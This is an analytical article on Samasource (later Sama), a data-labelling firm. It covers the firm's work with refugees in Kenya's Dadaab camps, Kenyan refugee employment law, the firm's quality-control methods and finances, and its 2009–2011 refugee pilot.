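# Samasource and the outsourcing of AI data labelling to refugees and people in poverty

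## The company, the work and the law in Kenya's camps

Samasource was a San Francisco organisation that sold data work to technology companies and gave the work to people living in poverty, many of them in East Africa. Leila Janah founded it in 2008. It became Sama in 2021, and by November 2026 it was closing down and liquidating its assets. Most of the work was labelling. Workers looked at photographs, sentences or search results and recorded what they saw, and clients used those records to build and check machine-learning systems. Workers needed a computer, an internet connection, basic English and a few weeks of training, so in principle the work could go to people whom ordinary employers never reached. For a short time, Samasource's workers included refugees in the Dadaab camps in north-eastern Kenya.

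Refugees were a small share of the company's workers. By mid-2011 Samasource had trained 90 people in Dadaab, who were out of work at the time. In April 2026 a single round of redundancies in Nairobi covered 1,108 employees, about twelve times the number trained in Dadaab, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

Public debate about the company conflates three groups whose situations had little in common: refugees in camps, poor residents of Nairobi and other cities, and content moderators, whom Sama recruited from several African countries to review social media posts. Refugees in camps needed a pass to leave and had almost no chance of getting a work permit. Most of the city workers were not refugees and could look for other jobs, even if those jobs were bad. The moderators watched violent and abusive material all day, unlike workers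 who drew boxes around cars in images. A wage that looks good compared with what else a refugee could earn in a camp may be poor in Nairobi, and the moderators' trauma is weak evidence about the effects of image tagging.

### Why machine-learning systems need labelled data

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. In supervised learning, the most familiar method, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer a person has given for it. During training, the system guesses the label for each input, and an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce it. After many rounds, the guesses come close to the labels. Developers then test the system on labelled examples kept out of training to see how it handles new material. Careless labelling therefore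 puts errors into the system and can also keep the test from revealing them.

Adding such labels is called data annotation, or data labelling. In a typical job, a worker traces the outline of every pedestrian, cyclist and parked van in a frame from a car's camera, so that a driving system can learn to distinguish them from the road. Image tagging is simpler. The worker picks the words that fit a photograph from a shop's catalogue ("shoe", "red", "leather"), and a system trained on many such pictures can tag new ones itself. In search evaluation, the worker might be given the query "pharmacy open on Sunday" and a business listing, and check that the listing is for a pharmacy and that its hours are right. Engineers use thousands of these judgments to decide which version of a search engine ranks results better.

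Content moderation looks similar to data labelling because a moderator also looks at an item and picks a category, and the decisions can later train an automatic filter. But its immediate purpose is to remove forbidden posts, and that purpose determines what moderators have to look at.

Samasource combined microwork with impact sourcing. Microwork, a word Janah coined, is work created by splitting a large digital job into many small tasks, which different people complete online. Impact sourcing is outsourcing that deliberately hires people who are poor or shut out of formal jobs. A company can do one without the other. For example, an online marketplace can offer microwork to anybody with an account and have no social aim, while an impact-sourcing firm can employ people full time on ordinary office work. Samasource usually combined the two in delivery centres, which were offices run by Samasource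 or a local partner firm where workers sat together to complete clients' tasks.

### The company from 2008 to 2026

Janah took the idea from conventional outsourcing. As a management consultant she had worked on a call centre in Mumbai, where she met a young man who commuted from Dharavi, one of the largest slums in South Asia. She thought people like him elsewhere might be employed to do other digital work. In 2007 she left consulting for a visiting post at Stanford University's Program on Global Justice. That year she also co-founded a group on incentives for new medicines with Thomas Pogge, a philosopher known for his work on global poverty. She launched Samasource in 2008, at first under the name Market for Change.

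Samasource was a non-profit for its first eleven years, so it had no owners who could be paid a surplus. In 2019 the operation became a for-profit business, and the older non-profit became one of its shareholders. Investors could then buy shares, and the company raised 14.8 million dollars that November. Praise or criticism of "the non-profit Samasource" from before 2019 therefore concerns an organisation with a different legal form from the one that later moderated content for Facebook's owner, Meta, and labelled text for OpenAI.

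Janah died of a rare cancer in January 2020, aged 37. Wendy Gonzalez succeeded her as chief executive and led the company through its name change in 2021 and the disputes that followed. After Meta ended its contract in 2026, Sama issued the Nairobi redundancy notices. On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that, according to a letter to creditors, the company was winding down its operations and liquidating its assets.

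### Dadaab under the Refugees Act of 2006

Dadaab is a group of refugee camps in Garissa County, in dry country near the Somali border. The first opened in the early 1990s, when people were fleeing the civil war in Somalia. The three original camps had room for 90,000 people. In 2009, when Samasource's project there began, they held between 250,000 and 300,000.

Most of those people could not freely leave to look for work. Kenya practised encampment, a policy that required refugees to live in designated camps and travel only with permission. *The Refugees Act, 2006*, which the Republic of Kenya published in January 2007, was the country's first national law on refugees and provided for the policy's administration. A minister could designate refugee camps by official notice, and the officer in charge of each camp issued movement passes to refugees who wanted to travel outside it.

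The decisive clause on work was section 16(4), which placed refugees under the same restrictions on wage-earning employment as any other non-citizen. As the Nairobi law firm Oraro points out in *Distinguishing Refugees from Economic Migrants* (2026), this meant that refugees had to meet tests designed for economic migrants, such as having an employer's sponsorship or scarce skills. A foreign engineer whom a company brings to Nairobi can pass these tests easily, but a secondary-school leaver in Dadaab has no sponsor and could not readily travel to find one.

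Refugees needed both a pass and a permit to work in Nairobi. To work inside the camp, they needed an employer that was already there, usually an aid agency. The Kenya coalition for refugee economic inclusion notes in *Unlocking refugee work authorisation in Kenya* (2026) that humanitarian organisations often hire refugees as "incentive workers" and pay them less than Kenyans for equivalent work.

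Online work was attractive because refugees in Dadaab could label photographs without leaving the camp, and so without breaking the rules on movement. But it did not settle whether they needed a work permit. Section 16(4) concerned "wage-earning employment", and it is not clear whether that included piecework done inside a camp for a buyer abroad.

### What the 2021 Act changed

President Uhuru Kenyatta signed *The Refugees Act, 2021* (Republic of Kenya, 2021) in November 2021, and it came into force in February 2022. It repealed the 2006 Act and dropped section 16(4). In its place, section 28(5) gives recognised refugees a right to take up "gainful employment or enterprise", alone or with others, and to practise a trade or profession if Kenyan authorities accept their qualifications. Refugees also gained a right to identity documents, which banks, schools and tax offices ask for.

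The change on movement was smaller. The new law uses the term "designated areas" where the old one used "camps", and *Urban Refugee Policies and Legislation in Kenya and Uganda* (Ginn and Tang, 2025) interprets this as allowing refugees to move more freely in such areas outside the camps. But the Commissioner for Refugee Affairs still issues passes for travel beyond a designated area, and may exempt a refugee from living in one only for "compelling reasons". The Commissioner may also order a refugee to move from one designated area to another, and refusing is an offence. Outsiders who enter without permission face a fine of up to 200,000 shillings, five years in prison or both, so a firm opening a delivery centre in a camp would need official consent for its managers to enter.

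The right to work begins with a qualification, "Subject to the laws applicable". Kenya's Citizenship and Immigration Act of 2011 requires non-citizens to hold a work permit, and refugees apply for one known as Class M. Section 28 of the 2021 Act does not mention permits, so it is unclear whether the 2011 requirement still applies to refugees.

Oraro argues that refugees should not need a work permit, because Parliament replaced a restriction with an entitlement, and the later and more specific of two conflicting statutes normally prevails. Section 28(5) also requires officials to consider refugees' "special circumstances", which would be odd if they were meant to treat refugees exactly like economic migrants. On this reading, a refugee identity document should be enough for an employer. But the drafters made the entitlement "subject to the laws applicable", and that phrase most naturally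 refers to immigration law. An analysis of Kenyan law by the United Nations refugee agency (UNHCR 2026) treats the permit as necessary for formal wage work. Officials still require it, and an employer who hired a refugee without one would be taking a real legal risk.

### Getting a Class M permit

The permit is free, but to apply, a refugee first needs an employer willing to hire them. According to Ginn and Tang, the application then requires a refugee identity card, a tax number, a recommendation from the Department of Refugee Services and a signed letter to the head of immigration. The employer must show on the application form that no Kenyan with equivalent skills was available, but there is no clear guidance on what counts as proof. For entry-level work such as image tagging, in a country with many unemployed school leavers, that condition looks nearly impossible to meet honestly.

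Many people are stopped well before that stage because the government has not yet decided their claims, so they have no refugee identity card. More than 168,000 asylum seekers were waiting for a decision in January 2024, up from 60,000 in March 2021. The Kenya coalition for refugee economic inclusion says that applicants must also produce a tax compliance certificate and a passport, both of which depend on the national registry, and the registry does not hold refugees' data. Ginn and Tang found reports of refugees who obtained permits without a passport, so officials evidently do not always apply the rule. Employers often ask to see a permit before they will offer a job, but the applicant needs the job offer to get the permit.

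Ginn and Tang cite average waits of 3 to 6 months for a permit. The coalition gives a range of 3 to 24 months and reports lost applications and repeated journeys from the camps to Nairobi. Because a permit covers one role with one employer, an applicant whose job disappears during the wait may have to start again. This makes the system a very poor fit for data work, where a client can end a project at short notice.

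Nobody knows exactly how many refugees get permits, and Kenya's statistics bureau told the coalition's members in February 2026 that it had no accurate data. The coalition estimates that almost 100 permits are issued a year. It also cites a 2025 finding by the advocacy group Refugees International that under 2 per cent of refugees had permits, which the coalition converts to about 8,000 people and considers too high. The two figures measure slightly different things, since one counts permits issued in a year and the other counts people who hold them. An advocacy group also has some reason to stress how few permits there are. Still, even 8,000 people would be only about 1 per cent of a refugee population of 852,000, the figure in Capital FM's *Kenya Refugee Population Hits 852,000, as Govt vows financial inclusion* (2026).

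### Where things stand in 2026

The government launched the Shirika Plan in March 2025 as an alternative to encampment. The plan would turn Dadaab and Kakuma, the other large camp complex, into municipalities run by the counties, with roads, clinics and schools that refugees and their Kenyan neighbours would share. Its three phases run to 2036, according to allAfrica's *Kenya Wants to Close Refugee Camps* (2026), and the estimated cost is 943 million dollars.

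Crane (2026) reports in *Kenya's refugee policies win international praise, but fall short at home* that by October 2026 donors and the government had announced only 23 per cent of that money as secured. Food rations had meanwhile fallen to 28 per cent of the recommended amount. Crane sees a pattern in which Kenya designs ambitious policies with Western donors, the donors withdraw, and politicians who portray refugees as a security threat then face no consequences for dropping the reforms. The government's attempts to close Dadaab give this account some support. It announced the camp's closure in 2016 and again in 2021, and Kenyan courts stopped it both times. During the second attempt, some officials were negotiating a closure date with UNHCR while others drafted the liberal Refugees Act.

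Lack of money explains the permit problem less well, because accepting a refugee identity card as proof of the right to work would cost the state very little, whereas roads and clinics are expensive. The coalition proposes a more cautious step, a pilot in which 500 qualified refugees would get work authorisation in 2026 through a coordinated process, with the government making the final decision. The coalition has some reason to expect demand for these workers from Sama's own industry, business process outsourcing, in which companies do office tasks for other firms. Companies in the industry report strong performance from the refugees they employ.

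Refugees who live in cities have gained least from all this. About 112,000, or 13 per cent of the registered total, were in Nairobi in April 2025, and Ginn and Tang expect the Shirika Plan to have little effect on them. Many people without a permit turn to informal work or small trading, but this has become less secure too. In September 2026 President William Ruto ordered foreigners who run small businesses to close them. DW reported him as saying that Kenya wanted investors, "not traders and hawkers". Ruto singled out informal traders from China. It was unclear whether the order also covered refugees, and the Center for Global Development called on the government to settle the question urgently in *Kenya's Small-Business Crackdown Risks a Hammer Blow to Refugees* (2026).

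## How a client's contract was split into small paid tasks

Kenyan law determined which refugees could take a job, and the supply of jobs depended on technology companies, most of them in northern California, that had more pictures and records than their own staff could process. Samasource split these companies' orders into questions that a worker could answer in seconds or minutes. Nearly all accounts of this process describe centres for poor residents of cities, towns and villages in Kenya, Uganda, India and Haiti, and few of those workers were refugees.

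### From a client's order to a single question

Getty Images, which supplies photographs and other digital media, was one of Samasource's steadiest clients. Meyers, Minic and colleagues (2017) report in *The Nexus of Microwork and Impact Sourcing* that Getty processed more than 40,000 still images a day. Getty hired Samasource to tag some of them so that customers could search for them. The researchers held more than 40 interviews and consultations, mostly with providers, clients and donors. Limited funding meant that the study largely left out workers' views, so it is a better source on procedure than on what the jobs were like.

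Janah told Big Think that, for a client such as Microsoft, working with Samasource was like working with any other data services company. A small staff in the United States dealt with clients. Harvard Business Review's *The Microwork Solution* (2012), by Francesca Gino and Bradley Staats, counts 30 people at headquarters. About half worked in field operations, and the rest handled sales, technology, fundraising and administration.

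Contracts in this industry usually required a set share of the work to be correct, often around 90 per cent. Once the contract was agreed, Getty's staff spent little time on the details, because Samasource designed the tasks and oversaw the checking. Project managers in the United States split the work into tasks. For a new client or an unfamiliar kind of work, they first ran a small pilot to see whether workers understood the written instructions. Most projects needed several rewrites of the instructions before speed and quality improved.

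For one of Getty's tasks, workers looked at a set of photographs and decided whether a certain person was in each one. Splitting the work into questions this narrow makes it easier to check. If a manager asks two people to describe a photograph for a catalogue, they will write different descriptions, and neither will be exactly wrong. A second person can confirm the answer to a narrower question, such as whether the photograph shows a child, whether it was taken indoors or whether anyone is facing the camera. New workers can also learn to answer one such question at a time.

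A worker who sees only one question may not know what the answer is for. Some providers disliked the word "microwork" for this reason, and the head of iMerit, an Indian firm that took on some of Getty's tagging through Samasource, told Meyers and colleagues that staff needed to see how their task fitted into the wider process. Samasource also gave its workers some of that context. It helps when the instructions don't cover a case, such as whether a face on a poster counts as a person. A worker who knows that Getty's customers will be searching for portraits can then make a sensible guess.

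### Training workers and choosing a centre

Samasource originally hoped to operate without offices, using software to send tasks to anyone in the world with a computer and an internet connection. It never found a way to do this while also providing reliable quality, training and benefits, so it sent the tasks to delivery centres.

Recruits at the partner centres received two to four weeks of computer training, according to RESET's *Fighting Poverty Through Microwork* (2015). *Think smaller* (2013), a summary of Staats's research by UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where he worked, describes a "train-the-trainer" system in which Samasource prepared local instructors, who then taught office routines to people in their first job. Samasource's managers found that these routines, including equipment care, needed a good deal of attention. Some clients' work required more training. For Walmart,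 Samasource set up a course on online retail for a team that worked only on that account.

Samasource then chose the centre whose workers best suited the project. Its software also assessed individual workers so that managers could match them with tasks. Workers had online profiles for this purpose as early as 2010. Teams could grow quickly, and when TripAdvisor enlarged one project, Samasource raised the number of workers from 20 to nearly 200.

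At the centre, workers logged in to a web platform called SamaHub. The client's images came in through the platform, workers labelled them, reviewers checked a sample, and the finished data went back to the client the same way. Centres of this kind usually ran shifts around the clock to match clients' schedules.

### Checking and correcting the answers

Providers with their own centres employed reviewers, called quality leads, who checked some of the finished tasks every day. In an example from Sama's *Sampling Portal*, a guide to the company's later software, a manager draws 10 per cent of the tasks at random, inspects them closely and sends comments to the workers. If the sample meets the standard in the service agreement, the manager approves the whole batch, and it goes to the customer.

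Reviewing a tenth of the work is far cheaper than reviewing all of it, but a sample can mislead. Suppose a contract requires 90 per cent of tasks to be right, and the workers got 88 per cent right in a batch of 1,000. A manager who checks 100 of those tasks at random will find 90 or more correct about one time in three, and wrongly approve the batch.

Quality leads could reject a poor answer and return it to the worker with advice on how to improve. They also tried to find the cause. If the worker had misunderstood the task, more explanation might be enough, but some tasks were too hard for the person who had received them. When the same error recurred, the leads changed the training material.

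Another check uses tasks whose answers the managers already know, which the industry calls gold. Sama mixes them into the ordinary queue without telling workers which they are, then uses the scores to decide who needs coaching and on what. The drawback is that workers spend paid time on questions that somebody has already answered. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, from the engineering blog of the medical AI company Qure.ai, describes one such system, in which each batch of 30 audio recordings contains 27 real tasks and 3 gold ones.

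On open crowdsourcing platforms, where clients never meet the workers, some people cheated on hidden gold by sharing the known answers in spreadsheets or writing programs to supply them. Providers and clients told Meyers and colleagues that they saw less of this in impact sourcing. The providers had a commercial interest in saying so, but it is plausible that people with a steady job and a supervisor nearby have less reason and less chance to cheat.

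Gold questions, which have known answers, can be used to teach workers as well as test them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports experiments in which workers drew boxes around objects in images. Stopping early is tempting in this task because one picture may need two boxes and the next may need twenty. Showing workers that some questions had known answers improved the accuracy of the boxes, after some refinement of the method, by 7 per cent over the baseline.

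### Majority votes and shared mistakes

A provider can also put the same question to several people. Digital Divide Data, another impact-sourcing organisation, did something similar on its first project, digitising old issues of the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper. Two people typed each text separately, and differences between the versions exposed errors. Accounts of Samasource's process cover sampling and gold in more detail, but repeated labelling is a standard method in the industry, and its costs and limits are easy to calculate.

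In an illustrative example, three workers each judge whether a photograph shows a particular person. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one worker's error does not make another's more likely. All three are right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 24.3 per cent, where the 3 reflects that any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority answer is therefore correct 97.2 per cent of the time. Compared with using one worker, this reduces the expected number of errors in 1,000 photographs from 100 to 28 and triples the labour cost.

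The manager can get the same result more cheaply by asking two workers first and bringing in a third only if they disagree, which happens with 18 per cent of the photographs. The average photograph then needs 2.18 answers instead of 3. Neither method improves accuracy much when the workers are weak. If each worker is right only 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time.

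It is doubtful that workers in a delivery centre answer independently, because they have read the same instructions, heard the same trainer, and can ask the person at the next desk. If all three workers labelling an image decide that a face on a poster does not count as a person, and the client thinks it does, they will all give the same wrong answer. The manager will see a unanimous vote and have no reason to check it.

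The effect can be large. Suppose each worker is still right 90 per cent of the time, but everybody misreads the same 5 per cent of photographs, which account for half of each worker's errors. The majority is then right 94.2 per cent of the time instead of 97.2 per cent. Hiring more voters cannot raise the figure above 95 per cent, because they misread those photographs too.

Some features of Samasource's system made shared mistakes more likely. When one instructor teaches a whole centre, the instructor passes any misunderstanding on to everyone. Workers were also far removed from the client's customers. eBay told Meyers and colleagues that judging whether an item matches a search takes background knowledge that workers in developing countries might lack. If so, a whole team could misread an American shopper's query in the same way.

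The Qure.ai engineers make the same point about small teams and recommend hidden gold tasks as the remedy. These help only if they include the confusing cases and whoever wrote the answers understood what the client wanted. In the poster example, somebody has to ask Getty what it wants. A good pilot reveals such questions while there is still time to change the instructions.

A 2014 pilot in Nicaragua went badly because the impact-sourcing provider had no local managers who could support the workers, check quality and take problems back to the client. The provider, which Meyers and colleagues do not name, had agreed to transcribe Mexican civil records that went back to the 1800s, many in difficult handwriting. It had never worked in Spanish or in that region. The client withdrew the remaining work, and later thought that workers had needed training in old handwriting and time to practise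 before they started on real records.

### Partner firms and company-run centres

Until 2015 Samasource relied on other firms to employ most of the people who did its work. In 2010 it told the Buckminster Fuller Institute that it vetted and trained local companies, then sold their services to clients. It had 18 such partners at the time. Samasource found them by holding information sessions in places where it wanted to operate, and entrepreneurs who came had to bring their own capital. The partners provided the buildings and computers, which saved Samasource that cost, and they hired the workers and managed them day to day. Samasource found the clients and divided up the projects.

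The partner also paid the wages. Samasource required employers at the centres to set them using the Fair Wage Guide, a tool for working out local pay, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Leila Janah helps people in the developing world find work* reported in 2014. Most providers with physical centres paid by the day rather than by the task, according to Meyers and colleagues. Workers therefore did not lose pay when the work was slow or the images were hard.

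Daproim, a Kenyan firm founded in 2006 and one of Samasource's early partners, had a different system when Meyers and colleagues studied it. It had about 100 full-time staff and used around 400 university students, who could often work from campus computer rooms. Its chief executive, Caroline Wanjiku, said that pay depended on quality and that workers received nothing for rejected work, about 5 per cent of the total. Most rejections led to further training. These terms date from about 2017 and may differ from those for Daproim's earlier Samasource projects.

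At a centre that pays by the day, a worker still earns while redoing a rejected task, so the employer loses the time, whereas under Daproim's rule the worker loses it. The rule may encourage care, but workers also lose time to errors that come from confusing instructions, and careful work does not prevent those errors.

Samasource had trouble finding out what its partners were doing. Its staff said that some partners had falsely claimed to have delivered training or welfare measures, and it ended some partnerships after workers complained of poor pay, bad treatment and sexual harassment. Clients had the same problem. Ancestry.com, a family-history company, heard that one of its suppliers had not paid a worker in Uganda. The supplier's owners gave only a vague explanation, and Ancestry.com stopped doing business with them.

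Daproim, by contrast, argued that non-profit intermediaries expected for-profit partners to pay for training and welfare that only a grant-funded organisation could afford. Another provider complained that intermediaries undervalued the role of local firms. Both accounts can be true, since Samasource's partners had agreed to meet its conditions but some had little money to do so.

Samasource opened its own centre in Nairobi in 2015, partly to control quality and working conditions, and later ran another in Gulu, in northern Uganda. It employed the workers at both centres and set their pay. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, cites research that put pay at the Nairobi centre at about 301 dollars a month with benefits, though whether that was enough to live on is disputed. Samasource also offered transport stipends and subsidised meals, and started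 a ten-week course for young people who lacked the computer skills for its jobs. Workers in Uganda, India and Haiti apparently received less training.

The change was gradual, and Samasource kept its partners in India. Some of Getty's photographs still passed through Samasource and then iMerit before they reached a worker. When a client paused a project, partners mainly bore the cost of their own idle staff, but running a centre in Nairobi meant that Samasource had to keep paying wages and rent there itself. A university library in San Francisco, for example, had hired Samasource to index documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, then suspended the work for about a year because of funding problems. Over time, Samasource became choosier and looked for long projects that were central to a client's business.

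### Client fees, wages and donations

A client's fee had to cover the workers' pay, the costs and profit of any partner, and Samasource's staff and software in the United States. For most of Samasource's non-profit years, the available figures allow only a rough estimate of how much reached the workers.

By late 2012 the centres had paid more than $2 million to more than 3,000 workers, according to Harvard Business Review. That is around $670 per person over four years, so many must have worked only briefly or part-time. Giving Compass put the total at over $10 million around the time Janah's book *Give Work* came out in 2017. On these figures, workers received roughly $8 million over the next five years, or about $1.6 million a year.

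Meyers and colleagues give Samasource's total revenue as 5.9 million dollars, without saying for which year. If that year was typical, a little over a quarter of the organisation's income went to workers' pay. But only half of its funding in 2014 came from client fees. If client fees also made up half of the 5.9 million, pay was slightly more than half of what clients spent. Both estimates are rough, because the business was growing, so wages were probably above the five-year average by the end of the period, and because the totals for pay appear to come from Samasource itself.

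Donors supplied much of the rest. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about 1.6 million dollars for its work in Kenya, in three phases between 2009 and 2015, according to Vota, who cites a case study from Solutions for Youth Employment, a programme hosted by the World Bank. Google's charitable arm also gave money, as did the MasterCard Foundation, starting in 2012. In March 2017 Samasource told a meeting in New York that donors had subsidised it heavily for eight years, nearly its whole existence.

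It is unclear how much the subsidy benefited workers and how much it benefited clients. Samasource's managers said that keeping prices low limited what they could spend on training and benefits, and donations could fill that gap. But a grant that pays for training also lets an organisation charge its clients less. Mary Forster of Getty said that Samasource cost significantly less than a traditional outsourcing firm, which had made it very attractive. Many of Samasource's for-profit competitors felt disadvantaged because they had to fund workers' training and welfare from what clients paid them. Some of the donors' money therefore probably went towards lower prices for clients, though lower wages and overheads in East Africa and India would have made the service cheap anyway.

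Meyers and colleagues interviewed ten buyers of microwork, not all of them Samasource's customers. Nearly all put quality first, usually followed by punctuality and then cost, and they generally ranked social impact last. A Pinterest employee said that the company would choose impact sourcing if quality, price and convenience were equal, but would not pay extra for it. Vota recalls that clients had described impact to the researchers as "the cherry on top", but that remark seems to come from the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm the ranking.

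At least one client, the library with the tobacco documents, was an exception. It spoke to a wide range of suppliers and chose Samasource because of its mission. It liked the idea that money from an industry it considered exploitative would pay for jobs and training in India. Tony MacDonald, who worked for Samasource, described a more common pattern, in which a client's social responsibility department made the introduction but the contract lasted only as long as the results were good.

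Donors were becoming less enthusiastic. Rockefeller had pledged nearly 100 million dollars in 2013 to a wider programme on digital jobs in Africa, but it later shifted away from online work, which had not been as "catalytic" as it had hoped. Staff at the MasterCard Foundation worried that the work was unpredictable, paid unsustainably low wages and offered no clear career path. These concerns were about microwork in general, and they apply more strongly to people who compete for tasks on open platforms than to employees at a centre.

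By mid-2016, Samasource's cash income had caught up with its spending, and its managers expected it to be fully self-supporting by the end of that year. They took this as proof that a business could cover its costs and still do social good. It also meant that the jobs would depend more on clients, who cared much more about quality and price than about who did the work.

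## Samasource's projects in Dadaab and Haiti, 2009 to 2011

Samasource first tried to bring this work to refugees in 2009. It then had an all-volunteer staff and only about $50,000 from donors, according to its entry for the Buckminster Fuller Institute. Janah had read in an Oxfam report that a Dutch charity had set up a computer room in the Dadaab camps. She wondered whether refugees could use it to do paid work for companies in San Francisco.

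### The pilot of June 2009

Janah arrived in Dadaab in an armed convoy in June 2009. CARE, the aid agency that managed the camps, helped to select 16 young refugees for her, nine of them women. The refugees had to have some schooling and basic English, so they were probably better educated than most of the camps' residents.

Janah described the pilot a few months later in *How African refugees are scoring Silicon Valley Internet jobs* (Boing Boing, 2009). She spent an hour explaining how Samasource worked and gave the trainees email addresses and logins for CrowdFlower. CrowdFlower, a San Francisco company also known as Dolores Labs, split clients' online jobs into small tasks and sent them to workers in many countries. The refugees did web searches and transcription, tested apps, and worked as virtual assistants, doing office tasks remotely. Lukas Biewald, CrowdFlower's founder, followed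 their results from California.

Samasource then planned a 16-week programme. It would spend four weeks training 12 team leaders and another four training 180 young people, who would then do eight weeks of paid work. Each leader would have a team of 15. Even if everything had gone to plan, most participants would have earned an income for only two months, and any work after that would have depended on clients.

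### Checking refugees' answers with a phone app

On 28 September 2009 CrowdFlower and Samasource released Give Work, an iPhone app that let people in rich countries do some of the same tasks as the refugees. Lasica, in *CrowdFlower & Samasource tap the cloud to fight poverty*, gives the example of a company in the American Midwest that wants to know whether online images have copyright problems. A refugee in Dadaab checks the images, and an iPhone user then verifies the refugee's work by looking at the same ones.

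A second opinion normally costs as much as the first, but the iPhone users worked for free. In VentureBeat's *new iphone app let users give work to refugees in africa*, Biewald said that this made the arrangement more affordable, especially for smaller businesses. CrowdFlower checked the phone users' answers, then used those answers to test the workers in Kenya and show them what a good answer looked like. The reports do not mention donations of money through the app, so the refugees' pay presumably still came from clients.

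Accounts of the app disagree about when refugees were paid. *Outsourcing that is very cool and helps the extremely poor* (2009), a post on the blog Wronging Rights, interprets the comparison of refugees' answers with phone users' as part of the training. Trainees whose answers were consistently correct would "graduate" to paid jobs, which implies that they practised without pay. The App Store description in AppAdvice's *Give Work* (2009) promises payment when the worker's answer matches the phone user's and the task passes verification. That description mentions the Haiti earthquake, so it must have been revised in 2010 or later, and the rule may have changed by then.

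Paying refugees only for matching answers would leave some correct work unpaid. Suppose a refugee and a phone user each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Their answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The refugee would go unpaid for the other 18 per cent, despite being right in half of those cases. CrowdFlower's own checks might have prevented some of these losses.

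### Did the refugees match other workers?

Two days after the training, Janah called Biewald to ask how the refugees were doing. By her account, he said they were "getting the same results as our for-profit clients" and sometimes did better. By "clients" he presumably meant CrowdFlower's other workers. The claim that the refugees matched the quality of workers elsewhere depends on this remark, which included no error rates or list of the tasks compared.

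Two days could have been long enough for a fair test of simple work. CrowdFlower would have needed about 700 checked answers from each group for a standard statistical test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between workers who are right 90 per cent of the time and workers who are right 85 per cent of the time. The 16 refugees could have supplied their share by doing about 44 tasks each. But a good result would have applied only to a small group with above-average schooling, at the start of a new and exciting job. It could not have shown how well they would work after three months, or how well the next 180 trainees would.

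Biewald gave a less favourable account when the app came out. VentureBeat reports that Samasource's workers were more likely to make mistakes, partly because their cultural background made some tasks difficult. One of the app's tasks, for example, was to judge the feeling expressed in a Twitter post, which an American would often find easier than someone who had grown up in a refugee camp. CrowdFlower could therefore send them only larger jobs, because these left more room for checking and a few errors mattered less.

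Both of Biewald's statements may be true, but of different tasks. A refugee who reads English can look up an address as well as anybody, but may misunderstand an American joke. Both accounts were also promotional, since Janah wanted clients for the refugees and Biewald was launching an app to fix the accuracy problem. But Biewald had little commercial reason to exaggerate a weakness in workers whose services he was selling, so his later statement deserves more weight.

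### What the refugees earned

Samasource does not seem to have published pay records for Dadaab. The closest figure is a points total in its entry for the Buckminster Fuller Institute, written around late 2009. The app had produced more than 20,000 completed tasks and 100,000 points since October, or about five points a task. Silicon Valley Watcher's *CrowdFlower* listed what the points were worth. Five points bought a tomato or a large banana, 100 bought half a fish and some bread, and 500 bought a large sack of charcoal.

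At those rates, the 100,000 points were worth 1,000 portions of fish and bread. If the 16 pilot trainees had shared them, each would have received about 60 portions for several weeks' work. But it is unclear whether anybody in Dadaab ever spent a point. Silicon Valley Watcher describes the points as a currency that refugees earned, whereas VentureBeat describes them as a score for the people playing with the app. Some of the prices are also hard to believe. A text message cost 10 points, while five minutes of phone calls cost 1,000, as much as two large sacks of charcoal. The list's main purpose may have been to show phone users the value of their help.

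At least one refugee was paid. Paul Parach, a 24-year-old from Sudan, bought phone credit with his earnings and sent Janah text messages. Boing Boing claims that Samasource's 520 workers in six countries had made more than they would in years of camp labour at 50 cents a day. Samasource's total sales were then a little over 250,000 dollars, or around 480 dollars a worker. Two years of camp labour, at six days a week, would pay 312 dollars, so the claim is true only if at least about 65 per cent of sales went to the workers. The article does not give that share. Most of the 520 also lived outside Dadaab, so camp labour was not their alternative.

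Liepmann's *IPhone App Provides Kenyan Refugees With Jobs* publicised the app with a promise of "well-paying, dignified jobs" but named no wage. The following summer, SF Public Press' *'Socially responsible outsourcing' takes tech jobs to developing world* (2010) reported that Samasource's workers had inconsistent hours and earned a fraction of American wages, though it credited the organisation with lifting them out of poverty. That report concerned Samasource's workers in general, most of whom were not refugees.

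### Why the Dadaab project ended

By June 2011 the refugees were out of work again. Hegarty (2011) reported in *Work superhighway*, for the BBC World Service, that 90 had been trained since 2009, and attributed the end of the work to "operational difficulties". The original plan was to train twice as many young people in four weeks. Samasource was growing elsewhere, and had found work for 1,200 people in Kenya, India, Pakistan, Haiti, Uganda and South Africa, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Samasource Taps Silicon Valley To Create Jobs For Poor People in Africa*. Even if all 90 trainees had gone on to paid tasks, they would have made up less than 8 per cent of that total.

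Samasource had trouble keeping a programme manager in Dadaab. Somebody had to be there to explain clients' instructions, return rejected work and keep the computers running, and few people with those skills would have wanted a long posting to a remote camp near the Somali border. The transcription project in Nicaragua later failed because it lacked this kind of local manager.

Working under CARE, which ran the camps and had equipped two technology centres there with computers and broadband, was another difficulty. In a city, Samasource could drop an unsatisfactory partner and look for another, but in Dadaab it had no obvious alternative. CARE also had more urgent concerns than a technology company's deadline, because it was responsible for camps of about 300,000 people.

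The refugees had almost no chance of getting work permits, so it was risky to turn a training project into regular employment. Officials were also reluctant to build anything permanent in the camps, although the first camp had opened almost 20 years earlier. A delivery centre needs reliable electricity, a good internet connection and a room that keeps out dust, which are worth paying for only if the centre will stay open for years. The lack of a permanent site probably also made it harder to keep a manager.

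These explanations concern the camp and its administration rather than the refugees' ability. A shortage of suitable orders may also have contributed. CrowdFlower could send the refugees only its larger jobs, and the app would have solved that problem only if enough people had kept using it after the initial publicity.

### Translating emergency messages in Haiti

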